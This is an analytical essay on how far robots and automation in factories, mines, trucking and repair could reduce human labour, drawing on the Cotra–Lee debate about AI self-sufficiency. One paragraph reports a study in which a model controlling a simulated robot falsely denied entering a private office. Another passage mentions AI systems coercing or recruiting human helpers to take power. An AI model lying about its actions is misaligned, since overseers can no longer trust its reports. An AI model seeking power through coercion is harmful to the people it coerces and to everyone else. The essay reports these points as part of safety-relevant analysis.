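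UBTECH's planned output of six robots an hour is well below the threshold, but the number of motors those robots need is not. An engineer at the steelmaker Shougang told People's Daily Online that a humanoid typically has 40 to 50 motors, so making six an hour takes 240 to 300 motors an hour. Drexler's costs are invented for illustration, but they suggest a sensible division of labour in which special machines make motors, bearings and screws, and more flexible robots assemble the finished parts. FANUC's factories already look somewhat like this.

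Long chains of devices are also prone to stoppages. If each of 1,000 devices works 99.9% of the time and any stoppage halts the whole line, the line runs only 37% of the time. Factories can reduce the problem by storing parts between steps, as FANUC did with its cabinets, but people still have to fix the faults unless machines can do it.

A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to design and build the special machines. Drexler expects AI to do much of the design, and computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers to make the parts with little labour. People or adaptable robots would still assemble the machines, because assembly is hard to automate when each machine is different. Drexler considers this relatively unimportant because such assembly is infrequent. That makes sense for a factory that builds its equipment once and then produces the same goods for years. It is less convincing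 for an economy that tries to double its physical capital quickly, since building new production machines would then be a large part of its regular work. Drexler answers that such an economy could mass-produce these machines too, with human help where necessary. This seems plausible for common machines, but harder for equipment a factory needs only once.

### Robots made from other people's parts

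A robot factory with no workers would still depend on the human labour that went into its deliveries. In the Economic Policy Institute's figures for cars and various kinds of machinery, an industry's own workers hold 10% to 48% of the jobs needed to make the product. Suppose a factory making humanoid robots falls in that range, and moving materials takes a fifth of its working hours. If robots took over all of that work, each new robot would require 2% to 10% less human work, and the same people could make 2% to 11% more robots.

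FANUC is better evidence than UBTECH because it makes many of its own parts, including castings, motors, amplifiers and cabinets. Yaskawa also planned a new plant to make robots from the motor components onward, according to Fukuoka Prefecture's *Yaskawa Electric to Build New Factory for Robot Production* (2023). Yet FANUC still has 11,924 employees, according to Morningstar's *Fanuc Corp*. If each works 1,800 hours a year, dividing their hours among 8,000 robots a month gives about 220 hours per robot. The employee and robot counts are from different years, and the true figure for FANUC's own work must be much lower because many employees sell and service robots or make other products. The estimate also excludes hours worked at suppliers.

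Some of those suppliers do work that is far from automatic. People's Daily Online found a worker in a Shanghai garment workshop sewing padded covers that protect humanoids when they fall. Shougang took a year and more than 600 trials to develop a steel sheet 0.2 millimetres thick for humanoid motors.

At today's volumes, robot makers can rely on such suppliers without straining them. Shougang's chief technician estimates that 10,000 humanoids need about 100 tonnes of electrical steel, and China made 19.63 million tonnes of it in 2025. Even a million humanoids a year would use about 0.05% of that output. Output of a single product can therefore grow quickly by drawing a little steel, and the labor that makes it, away from cars and transformers. An economy can't multiply all its machines at once this way, because every production chain would need more steel and more steelworkers at the same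 time.

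## Automated mining and transport

The steel in a robot starts as iron ore, which passes through many machines and vehicles before it reaches a furnace. Driverless trucks and trains already do some of this work on a large scale. But the mines that use them still need people for most other jobs, including looking after the vehicles.

### From the drill to the crusher

At an open-pit mine, a drill bores rows of holes into the rock. A crew fills the holes with explosives and, once everyone has left the area, sets them off. Shovels load the broken rock into trucks, which carry ore to a crusher and waste rock to a dump. The crusher breaks the ore into pieces small enough for a conveyor belt.

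Drilling suits automation because the machine repeats the same motions at every hole. At a mine run by the Chinese steelmaker Pangang, converted drills level themselves, find the spot for each hole, change their own rods and detect faults, according to GSMA, a trade association for mobile networks. Blasting is less automated. Crews generally still place the explosives and connect the detonators, though Rollins (2026) mentions a robot that does hazardous blasting-related work in an open pit.

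*Robots revolutionizing risky mining operations* (Li, Yuan and Zhu, 2025) describes the work of Fu Qiang, a shovel operator at the Heidaigou coal mine in China. He sits in an office and uses a joystick to control a 700-tonne shovel that fills driverless trucks. The job has become safer and more comfortable, but the shovel still needs an operator, so the human share of loading has barely fallen.

Crushers and conveyors run continuously, and people mainly watch for faults, clear blockages and replace worn parts. People's Daily (2026) reports that the Baorixile coal mine in China runs its power supply, drainage, coal washing and loading for shipment from a central control system, without staff at the machines.

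### How a driverless truck finds its way

A central computer decides where each truck goes. Suppose a truck has just dumped its load. One shovel is five minutes away but will be busy with other trucks for the next 12 minutes, while another is nine minutes away and free. The computer should pick the farther one, because loading can start three minutes sooner. *Real-time scheduling method for unmanned mining trucks in open-pit mines* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that most existing methods estimate these waits from the trucks already on their way to each loading or dumping point, and presents a method that also allows for changing demand.

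The truck locates itself by combining satellite positioning with a digital map and data from its own cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The map needs updating all day as shovels dig and dumps grow. At the Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia, the trucks collect map data as they drive, and the system updates their shared map within minutes, according to Huawei's *World's First Fleet of 100 5G-A Autonomous Electric Mining Trucks*. The system also chooses each truck's parking spot at the dump in advance, so that trucks spend less time waiting for one another.

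The truck brakes by itself when it senses an obstacle, because waiting for a person to decide would take too long. Yimin's trucks can drive at 50 km/h and sense obstacles up to 40 metres away in heavy snow, in sandstorms or at night. If a truck takes half a second to react and then slows by 2 metres per second every second, it needs about 55 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 36 metres from 40 km/h, so it would have to drive more slowly in these conditions. Mines usually also make trucks stop if they lose contact with the network, and give ground staff a button that stops nearby trucks.

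People in the control room watch the traffic, close roads and deal with trucks that have stopped. At China's Zakhnuur coal mine, operators only manage the fleet, while the trucks detect many of their own faults, according to China Daily's *Autonomous extended-range mining trucks begin Inner Mongolia operations* (2025). At Pangang's mine, an operator can also take over a truck's controls remotely.

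### How many trucks drive themselves

The world had 1,070 autonomous haul trucks in 2022, 706 of them in Australia, according to *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024). GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 in July 2026, including some that are equipped to drive themselves but may not yet do so. The table adds GlobalData's earlier counts, which the trade publication Mining Technology reported.

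| July | Worldwide | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,080 | 562 | 1,518 |
| 2025 | 3,832 | 2,090 | 1,742 |
| 2026 | 5,684 | 3,843 | 1,841 |

In the latest year, China added about 1,750 trucks and the rest of the world about 100. Some of the Chinese increase may be trucks that GlobalData had missed in earlier counts. Tech Edition's *The future of mining* (2025) reports more than 1,500 trucks in China by September 2024, far above the 562 in the table, and People's Daily reports over 4,000 at the end of 2025. Even so, the worldwide fleet has grown faster than Mining Technology expected in 2025, when it forecast close to 5,000 trucks by the end of 2030.

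The largest fleet of driverless trucks at a single mine in 2025 was the 420 at Baishihu, a coal mine in northwest China. Rio Tinto had 305 that July, which it uses at iron ore mines in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia. It has received its 300th driverless truck there from the Japanese manufacturer Komatsu, according to AlCircle's *Rio Tinto welcomes 300th Komatsu autonomous haulage truck at Pilbara operations, WA*. Pitts (2026) reports that Komatsu's driverless trucks have moved more than 11.5 billion tonnes of material.

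Most mining equipment still needs an operator on board. *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* (Robarts, 2025) reports that only 4.2% of the world's mining trucks, surface drills and underground loaders were autonomous, autonomous-ready or remote-controlled in November 2025.

A driverless truck moves about as much rock as one with a driver, or somewhat more because it needs no breaks or shift changes. Huawei's *North China's Yimin Mine deploys world's first fleet* (2025) reports that driverless trucks at Yimin reached 87% of human drivers' productivity in early tests and 120% by 2024. People's Daily gives 98% and 107% for two other Chinese mines. Zhang (2026) reports that the Chinese supplier Eacon, which has more than 2,300 trucks in operation, puts its fleet roughly level with human drivers. These figures may be too favorable because they come from companies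 that run or sell the trucks. Even so, they show only modest gains in output, and the main saving is in drivers' time.

### What happened to Yimin's drivers

At the Yimin mine, 24 people in a control room run 100 driverless trucks, which is about 6% of the drivers that the same number of trucks used to need. The mine used to run about 300 trucks with 1,200 drivers in its busy season, or four per truck because the trucks ran day and night, so 100 trucks would have needed about 400 drivers. Tech Edition compares the 24 people with more than 1,000 drivers, which suggests that only 2% of the work remains, but 100 trucks would not have needed that many drivers.

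Wage figures support an estimate of 400 drivers rather than 1,200. The China National Coal Association estimates that 100 driverless trucks save about 40 million yuan ($5.6 million) a year in drivers' pay. That is a plausible 100,000 yuan per driver if there were 400 drivers, but only 33,000 yuan if there were 1,200. Even 400 may be too high, because the new fleet may have replaced fewer than 100 old trucks. The new trucks carry 90 tonnes each, while Mining Technology reports that the diesel trucks in Yimin's earlier trials carried 172 tonnes.

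It's also unclear whether 24 is the whole control-room staff or the number on duty at once. If the 24 work in four shifts, six people look after 100 trucks at a time, or about 17 trucks each. If all 24 are on duty together, each looks after about four trucks, and the mine would need 96 controllers across four shifts, or 24% of the number of drivers (400).

### The jobs that remain at a mine

Hauling takes almost half the workforce at a traditional open-pit mine, according to Zhang. The table applies this to a hypothetical mine with 1,000 workers. The numbers for the other jobs are assumptions, and the mine's output stays the same.

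| Work | With drivers | Driverless trucks | Other vehicles driverless too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving haul trucks | 480 | 0 | 0 |
| Control room and recovery of stuck vehicles | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Running drills, shovels, bulldozers and graders | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| Blasting | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Repair, tyres and refuelling | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Crushing and conveyors | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Planning, supervision and other work | 90 | 90 | 90 |
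| Total | 1,000 | 560 | 420 |
| Human share | 1 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

Removing every truck driver leaves 56% of the human work, so the same 1,000 people could mine about 1.8 times as much. The estimate of 40 new jobs assumes that the control room needs 6% as many people as there were drivers, plus a small recovery crew. If the control room needed 24%, as in the less favourable reading of Yimin's figures, the human share would be about 65%. Automating the drills, shovels and other vehicles as well would lower the share to 42%, and the largest remaining group would be people who repair and refuel the machines.

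If hauling takes half of a mine's labour, automating all hauling can at most double output per worker. This casts doubt on a claim by Zhao Hongze, a mining researcher at China University of Mining and Technology in Beijing, who told People's Daily that Rio Tinto's unmanned mine project can be more than ten times as productive as a traditional mine. A tenfold gain would also require something like much larger machines, richer ore or automation of nearly all the other jobs.

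The trucks themselves create some of the remaining work. Worn tyres have to be removed with heavy lifting equipment, and roads need constant grading because ruts slow the trucks and damage their tyres. Yimin's trucks can report bad patches to maintenance crews, and the system can route trucks around a crew at work, but people still repair the road. According to Xataka On's *Data Replacing Humans*, automation removed 325 driving jobs at the Zakhnuur (also spelled Zaha Naoer) mine, but technicians still step in remotely when a truck reports a problem.

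Machines have taken over some of the upkeep. At Yimin, an automatic station changes a truck's battery in about five minutes and succeeds more than 98% of the time, Mining Technology reports. If 100 trucks each needed five changes a day, up to ten of those 500 changes would fail. One small crew could probably handle these failures, but it would have to be available day and night.

The driverless trucks may also be only part of a mine's fleet. The Baishihu mine already had 1,600 vehicles when Eacon began adding 400 driverless trucks, according to International Mining's *EACON to deploy 400 autonomous trucks at single Guanghui Energy mine* (2025). Eacon's trucks were brought in to remove the rock above the coal, so the mine's expected output of 40 to 50 million tonnes of coal that year cannot all be credited to them.

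### Trains and ports

Rio Tinto sends ore from its Pilbara mines to the coast on driverless trains. The system became fully operational in June 2019, a year after its first driverless delivery, which carried about 28,000 tonnes. The trains are 2.4 km long, and a return journey averages 800 km and takes about 40 hours, including loading and dumping, according to Hitachi Rail, which helped develop the system. Staff in Perth, 1,500 km away, set each train's route. Computers on board and in the control centre then take the train past 42 public level crossings on a network that links 16 mines with two ports, according to Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto's driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*.

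Trains on a 40-hour journey have to stop to change drivers. Driverless trains avoid those stops, but they save little labour per tonne. With one driver on board at a time, the journey takes about five seconds of driving per tonne of ore. A truck that carries 90 tonnes and takes half an hour per round trip needs 20 seconds per tonne, and hauling waste rock adds to this. Both figures are small compared with the total labour at American open-pit coal mines, which produced 10.32 tonnes per hour of work in 2021, according to People's Daily, or almost six minutes of work per tonne.

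Ore ports already need few people to handle cargo. A machine tips the wagons over, conveyors carry the ore to a stockpile, and a loader pours it into a ship. Container ports have more separate steps. At the most automated ones, driverless vehicles carry containers between the ship and the yard, and automatic cranes stack them. Operators in an office steer the cranes that load and unload the ship, or help with difficult lifts. Dock workers still fasten containers to the ship and handle the locks that hold them together.

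Suppose 12 people serve one quay crane: the crane driver, five truck drivers, two yard-crane drivers and four people who fasten and unfasten containers. If the crane moves 30 containers an hour, each container takes 24 minutes of human work. Driverless trucks and yard cranes, with one remote operator for every three quay cranes, would cut this to just under nine minutes, a human share of 0.36. If the automated system moved only 25 containers an hour, each would take more than ten minutes. These figures exclude repair staff, who would have more machinery to maintain.

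### How many vehicles one remote helper can support

Robotaxis offer the best public figures on remote help. In February 2026, Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, had about 70 remote agents on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The agents answer requests for information that the cars send in ambiguous situations, and a car's software can reject the answer. The agents don't drive the cars or watch them continuously.

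Parked cars need little help, so distance driven is a better measure than the number of cars. Waymo's cars drove just over 4 million miles a week, and keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week. Each hour of an agent's time supports about 340 miles of driving. At an average of 20 miles an hour, a taxi driver would need 17 hours to drive that far. Remote help would then take about 6% as much work as driving, the same as the more favourable estimate for Yimin. This leaves out the work of cleaning, charging and repairing the cars.

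Outsiders can't tell how much further the ratio could rise. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports answers from seven American companies, including Waymo, Tesla and the freight truck developer Aurora. None disclosed how often its vehicles need help. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that network delays and operators' qualifications varied between companies.

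The missing figure matters because the number of vehicles per helper depends on how often they ask and how long each answer takes:

vehicles per helper = u ÷ (r × t)

One helper can support u/(rt) vehicles, where r is the number of help requests per vehicle per hour, t is the number of hours each request takes, and u is the fraction of a shift the helper can spend answering requests. If each vehicle needs help once every two hours and each request takes three minutes, a helper who spends 60% of the shift answering requests can support 24 vehicles. If each vehicle needs help only once every ten hours, the same helper can support 120.

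Helpers can't be busy all the time, because requests arrive unevenly. A storm may stop many trucks at once, and they will have to wait unless extra staff are available. Small fleets also benefit less, because someone must be on duty day and night even if the trucks rarely need help. For Heidaigou's 17 driverless trucks, that would take at least four employees.

A remote helper can't solve every problem. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars often pull over when they can't reach a helper in time, and someone may then have to drive out to them. Helpers also make mistakes. American accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on a helper's incorrect information.

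Besides driving, freight drivers inspect the truck, secure the load, refuel and wait at warehouses. Suppose a delivery takes ten hours of a driver's time, eight of them on the road. If the truck drives itself and remote help takes 6% as long as the driving, people still work about two and a half hours per delivery, a human share of 0.25. If a person also drives the first and last hour through towns, the human share is about 0.44.

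### Why mines came first

A mine owner controls the mine's roads, so it can keep pedestrians out, widen bends and set the traffic rules. At Baishihu, for example, Eacon programmed its trucks to give way to the left at the owner's request. The trucks also repeat the same few routes, so engineers can map and test those routes thoroughly. Driverless freight trucks have to use roads their operators don't control and follow the rules that apply there. China generally allows driverless vehicles in mines and ports once it is clear who is responsible for safety, but only some provinces allow driverless trucks on motorways, with restrictions.

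High wages also strengthen the case for automation, especially because a truck that runs day and night needs four drivers. In the Chinese estimate, wage savings are about $56,000 a year per truck. If an Australian mine paid each driver $100,000 a year, it would save $400,000 per truck, about seven times as much. This helps explain why Australia had two-thirds of the world's driverless haul trucks in 2022.

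China has since overtaken it despite lower wages, so other pressures must matter too. Yimin had trouble finding drivers, and Chinese government guidelines call for machines to replace at least 30% of dangerous and heavy jobs in coal mines by 2026. Smaller mines may take longer to follow. Lin Qiao, a vice-president at Eacon, told Tech Edition that smaller mines tend to have more complex layouts, which makes driverless trucks harder to use.

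Truck driving employed hundreds of people at one site to do nearly the same thing all day, so one system could replace most of them. Few of the remaining jobs involve so many people or such repetitive work. Repair, blasting and road crews are smaller, and their work changes from day to day. Each further step in automation is therefore likely to save less labour than automating the trucks did, and to take more engineering.

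Even large labour savings in mining and transport would raise the output of a robot-making chain only a little. In the earlier example of a robot that embodies 60 units of labour, mining and materials account for 8 units and transport for 4. If the human share fell to 0.56 in mining and materials and to 0.25 in transport, the total would fall to about 53.5 units, and the same people could make about 12% more robots. This estimate is generous because it assumes that smelters and steelworks could save as large a share of their labour as a mine saves by removing its truck drivers.

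## The work that stays human longest, and how few people could do it

Once all its vehicles drive themselves, the example mine still has 420 workers, and 200 of them repair the machines, refuel them or change their tyres. In Binder's breakdown of an economy built to copy itself, maintenance and repair make up about 6% of all work, and construction and other field work about 11%. Robots have made much less progress in this work than in factories, even though people can learn many of these jobs in a few months.

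### Why repairs are harder than assembly

Suppose a pump fails in a chemical plant. A mechanic has to work out that the fault is in the pump rather than in a valve or the power supply, then squeeze past pipes added years after the pump. She shuts off the flow and the current, loosens rusted bolts she can feel but not see, swaps the pump, reconnects a stiff cable and checks for leaks. Her next job may be a conveyor belt in another building, where few of those movements will be useful.

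Factory engineers avoid these difficulties by bringing the work to the robot, so that the same part arrives in the same place every time. A repairer usually has to work on a machine where it stands. Repairs also vary a lot. If a part kept failing in the same way, the owner would probably replace it with a better one, which leaves the repair crew with unexpected faults.

Binder assumes AI that can already do any remote job, so finding the fault would no longer take a person, but a machine would still have to reach it and fix it. Cables and hoses are as hard to handle as wiring harnesses. The repair may also take force. A person braced against something firm can push about three times as hard as one standing free, and a robot could brace itself by clamping to a frame or a heavy cart. Binder expects work done by feel, such as tightening a fastener deep inside a cabinet, to be automated last.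 The robot's own hand can block its camera's view, and today's grippers have almost no sense of touch.

Much construction work is coarser. Excavators already level the ground, pumps deliver the concrete, and crews cast large walls flat on the floor slab and tilt them upright. People still join buried pipes, tie steel reinforcing bars, and catch and bolt the beams that a crane lowers. Binder thinks machines could do these jobs too, for example with robot arms on a boom lift in place of the workers' basket. Binder argues that nobody sells such a machine because until now no software could have run it.

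That seems plausible for a row of identical warehouses, but less so for the inside of a chip factory, where crews fit pipes, ducts and cables around one another in work that resembles repair. Binder didn't assess the construction tasks one by one, so this part of the case rests on judgement.

### Touch, and ways to do without it

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, thinks most humanoid makers are trying to teach dexterity from the wrong data. Figure and Tesla train their robots largely on videos of people using their hands. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that video leaves out most of what a hand senses. The smooth skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including roughly 1,000 at each fingertip, and muscles and tendons also sense force.

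Brooks cites a Swedish laboratory experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long, although she could still see the matches and feel the forces in the rest of her hand.

Brooks argues that computers' success in learning speech, images and language does not show that they could learn dexterity the same way, because the data they learned from was not raw. Engineers had spent decades working out how to record and transmit sound and pictures so that a distant person could understand them, and writing did the same for language. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. A system that learns by watching people tighten bolts therefore has no record of how hard they pressed or when the thread began to catch.

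Brooks is also sceptical because of the results of sixty-five years of research on robot hands. The usual hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s, and nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. He thinks profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

Binder accepts that robot hands are no match for human ones but thinks this matters little for production. People with numb fingertips can still pick up a full glass without spilling it. People who have lost an arm can farm, weld and do building work with a split hook, which is two rigid fingers worked by a cable. A machine also doesn't have to hold a tool the way a person does. An automatic screwdriver, for instance, can detect a crossed thread from the resistance to turning, so nobody has to feel it.

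Engineers can also change the equipment to suit robots. If a pump slides onto locating pins and its pipes and cables connect as it seats, a robot can replace it without working by feel. The broken pump then goes to a bench, where other machines can repair it under factory conditions or scrap it. Airlines and data centres already do many repairs by swapping whole units. Builders can assemble and test a power room in a factory and deliver it in one piece.

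Brooks and Binder disagree less than they seem to. When a reader pointed out that some people manage well without touch, Brooks replied that their dexterity is very different, and that people without arms can't do factory jobs unless someone restructures the work. The companies he criticises promise robots that don't need this restructuring, whereas Binder's argument relies on it. Brooks could therefore be right that humanoids won't soon take over a mechanic's job as it is today, and Binder could also be right that a new plant could need far fewer mechanics.

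New plants matter more with each doubling of physical capital. After three doublings, equipment that existed at the start makes up at most an eighth of the total. If all the newer equipment suited robots, people would be repairing only that eighth and whatever the robots couldn't handle. But the first doublings depend heavily on existing mines, power stations and factories, which were designed for human workers.

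Binder guesses that today's machines could not do a few percent of tasks even with human-level AI in control, mainly work done by feel, without seeing, and routing cables. A larger group could be automated only awkwardly. If people still had to do 3% of the original work, the same workforce could support up to about 33 times the output. This limit depends heavily on the guessed share, and at 6% it would be about 17 times.

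### What robots could do by late 2026

The software that Binder takes for granted is improving quickly but is not yet good enough for a repair crew. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1, with three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised a task five times, then tried it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, keeping only its notes and code from practice.

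OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought to the robot, and every model could walk the robot to a goal. But across all models, the robot put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and it never got any laundry into the washing machine. These failures fit Binder's expectations fairly well, since laundry is flexible and a dish rack leaves little room for a hand.

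On physical robots, the best language model finishes about one in ten of the hardest tasks in a leading benchmark, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Playground calculates that at the pace of progress since September, the top model would finish nine in ten a year later, taking about three minutes and $12 for each. At the slower pace of the previous two years, it would finish about a quarter.

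The faster trend covers less than three months, and much of the jump came from two models released within eight days, so the slower projection deserves at least as much weight. Even the faster one implies about $240 of computing for each hour of work, much the same as now, because it assumes only that robots fail less often. A lower cost would have to come from cheaper computing. Still, precision tasks, where repairs need progress, improved sharply in the three months after August 2026, having shown no measurable progress in the year before.

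Speed is another obstacle. In July 2026, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, and did better when they supervised a controller already trained for that robot. By September, GPT-6 Astra could specify exact gripper positions and briefly led a robot-control ranking ahead of specialised models. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, adds that the model had to pause for seconds at a time to plan its next movement. Such a pause is harmless before a robot loosens a bolt but too long when a heavy part starts to slip.

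In a simulated robotics test called RoboColiseum, researchers withheld feedback on how far each of the model's movements had missed its target. The model's success rate fell from 90% to 80%, and its average time rose from 32 minutes to 58, according to Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. All four leading language models in the comparison did worse than a specialised control program at jobs such as opening doors and pouring.

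A repair robot also has to report honestly what it has done. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put Claude models in charge of a simulated robot in situations designed to provoke failures. In 62 of 100 runs, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. Failure rates in real use would probably be much lower. But if plant owners can't trust a robot's report that a valve is closed, they will send a person to check, and much of the saving in labour will disappear.

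### How long until machines need no people at all?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon machines could do every remaining job. Cotra calls AI self-sufficient when AI systems, together with the mines, factories, chip plants, power stations and robots that sustain them, can keep growing without human thought or labour. If a plague killed everyone, the machines would have to repair what broke and also mine quartz, turn it into silicon and make more chips.

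Capable AI therefore also needs robots in place to do the physical work. Cotra explains in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that if people still ran the power stations by hand, AI capable of running them might not get robots in place before the grid failed. She expects owners throughout the AI industry to automate quickly once they can, and thinks the robots and machinery would arrive at most a couple of years after the necessary capabilities.

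Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's main reason is that practical problems in the physical world take longer to solve than software problems. About six years before the debate, he tried Starship's delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels, and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human help and thin profits held them back. Past predictions about robots lend his view some support. Bhamidipaty and colleagues recall a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every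 household in the country would have a robot by 2020.

Cotra thinks humanoids are of little use today mainly because their software is poor. If so, better AI could make existing bodies useful, and manufacturers could then make many more of them. She asks Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate a yearly doubling of production once everyone agreed the bodies were good enough. Lee agrees that manufacturing trends are fairly predictable but says durability is a separate problem, because a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week isn't worth buying.

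Lee talks of 100 million to a billion robots. If makers build 10,000 humanoids in the first year and double production every year, it takes a little over 13 years to build 100 million, or nine years if production triples every year. If each robot lasted only a week and nobody could repair it, keeping 100 million at work would require 5.2 billion new ones a year, which would take 19 doublings to reach. Poor durability would delay the result by about six years and use far more material. Cotra's ten years would require production to more than double every year, or a good deal fewer than 100 million humanoids.

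She sees two other ways her date could be met. Specialised machines could do much of the work, and very capable AI might develop small self-copying machines based on biology, which would not need today's factories. Lee doubts that such inventions would come quickly.

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch. Cotra would track the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoids built and the jobs that people still do in chip production. Lee would track how many humanoids companies make, what they cost and how easily owners can repair them. If robotics advanced fast but few humanoids appeared, he would see that as a sign that people were still essential. The evidence from 2026 favours Cotra on the pace of progress. Robot control has improved quickly since September, and UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of the year after selling 1,079 in all of 2025, which is roughly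 in line with sales doubling each year. Neither trend shows how long the robots last or how cheaply owners can repair them, which are two of Lee's main doubts.

### Thousands of people or tens of millions

Cotra also asks about an easier goal than full self-sufficiency, in which a few people remain to do unskilled work, wearing cameras and earpieces so that an AI can tell them what to do. She suggests that a thousand or a few thousand people might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee agrees that this could come a decade or more earlier than full self-sufficiency, but thinks it would take tens of millions of people. He later says he doesn't know whether the number is millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

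Part of the gap arises because Lee has in mind a modern civilisation with all its products, while Cotra counts only what AI systems need to sustain themselves. She guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. The number matters to her partly because AI systems might try to take power. If they needed only hundreds or thousands of helpers, they might be able to coerce or recruit that many people.

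Lee's best argument is that the remaining human work is spread across distant places. A robot may do 99% of a job, but if a chain needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the other 1%. Loggers and telephone line repairers are similarly spread out, and someone who is free for most of the day in Chile can't fix a cable in Norway.

Having to keep someone on duty at all times can make the human share much larger than a count of tasks suggests. A week has 168 hours, so covering it takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, not counting holidays. At a mine that once had 1,000 workers, that is 0.4% of the original workforce, and automating 99% of the work leaves more than enough hours to cover it. At a site that once had 50 workers, it is 8.4%, so automating 99% of the tasks would remove only about 92% of the paid work.

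Some sites need someone only part of the time. If a small site needs a visit every ten days, and each visit takes six hours including travel, one person could look after nine or ten sites. The table shows how many sites different numbers of people could cover.

| Arrangement | People per site | Sites for 1,000 people | Sites for 10 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person always on duty | 4.2 | 240 | 2.4 million |
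| Two always on duty, for safety | 8.4 | 120 | 1.2 million |
| One visit every ten days | 0.105 | 9,500 | 95 million |

Cotra's estimate of thousands of people therefore looks too low for any chain with thousands of mines, power stations and factories that each need someone on site. It becomes plausible if most sites can wait for a visiting crew. Owners can make waiting easier by keeping spare machines, so that if a plant has two pumps and needs only one, a repair can wait until next week. Lee's estimate of tens of millions would require millions of permanently staffed sites, or a lot of hands-on work at each site. The whole world economy might need that many people, but the estimate seems high for a chain that only makes machines, chips and power.

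Distance also limits growth less than Lee's argument might suggest. If a mine doubles its output and still needs one person on duty, the human work per tonne halves. Standby staff seriously limit growth only if it means opening more sites instead of enlarging old ones. But twice as many machines of the same kind break down about twice as often, so repair work per tonne does not fall in the same way.

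In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests measuring automation by how much output would fall if all the people left. She calls a sector "adequate" when machines alone can produce something, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise without people. This measure can differ sharply from the human share of the work. A mine whose machines do 99% of the work may stop within days if nobody can clear a blocked crusher. While people are still around, the hours they must work matter more for the growth of capital than what would happen if they left.

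### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee adds that machines might lack knowledge as well as hands. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears while the machines and textbooks remain. He says the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know things such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

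Cotra replies that companies would have a strong financial reason to train AI on such tasks before the experts were gone, and that more capable AI might also work out what it lacked by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and learning from the results.

The first reply is convincing for a gradual change, because the specialists are still there to correct the machines. Binder adds that a skill learned by one AI can be copied to others, while each human apprentice has to learn it afresh. But the reply depends on owners seeing enough profit in automating the work. Lee doubts that they would. He expects that chip factories have already automated most routine tasks, and that removing the last workers might not make the machines run much faster. Cotra answers that the gain would come from building more factories. AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can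 supply, and the debate's moderator, Clara Collier, points out that new American plants struggle to find trained staff.

The second reply is weaker where each experiment is slow. A wafer typically spends around three months in a chip factory, so 20 trials in a row would take five years if each one had to wait for a finished chip. Factories can shorten the search greatly by testing many wafers at once and measuring them partway through, but an AI still can't learn the result of a step until it has been run. An AI can also lack small pieces of practical knowledge. In the RoboColiseum test, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, and lifted it properly only when someone told it to hold the handles.

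Lee's scenario is therefore a strong objection to the idea that machines could survive a sudden loss of all people, but a weaker one to the idea of a chain that needs fewer people each year. In a gradual transition, the last specialists can keep the factory running while the machines learn. The number of specialists could still limit how many new factories open at once.

### People working under AI direction

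Before robots are ready, AI can increase physical output by telling people what to do. A worker with a camera and an earpiece could replace an unfamiliar pump while the AI identifies each bolt, warns about live cables and checks the result. The worker supplies touch and dexterity, which machines lack, and needs much less training than a mechanic.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate in their Forethought note that the possible gain is roughly tenfold. Their factors of two for workers, three for organisations and two for people who leave desk jobs multiply to twelve, but the evidence for these factors is uneven.

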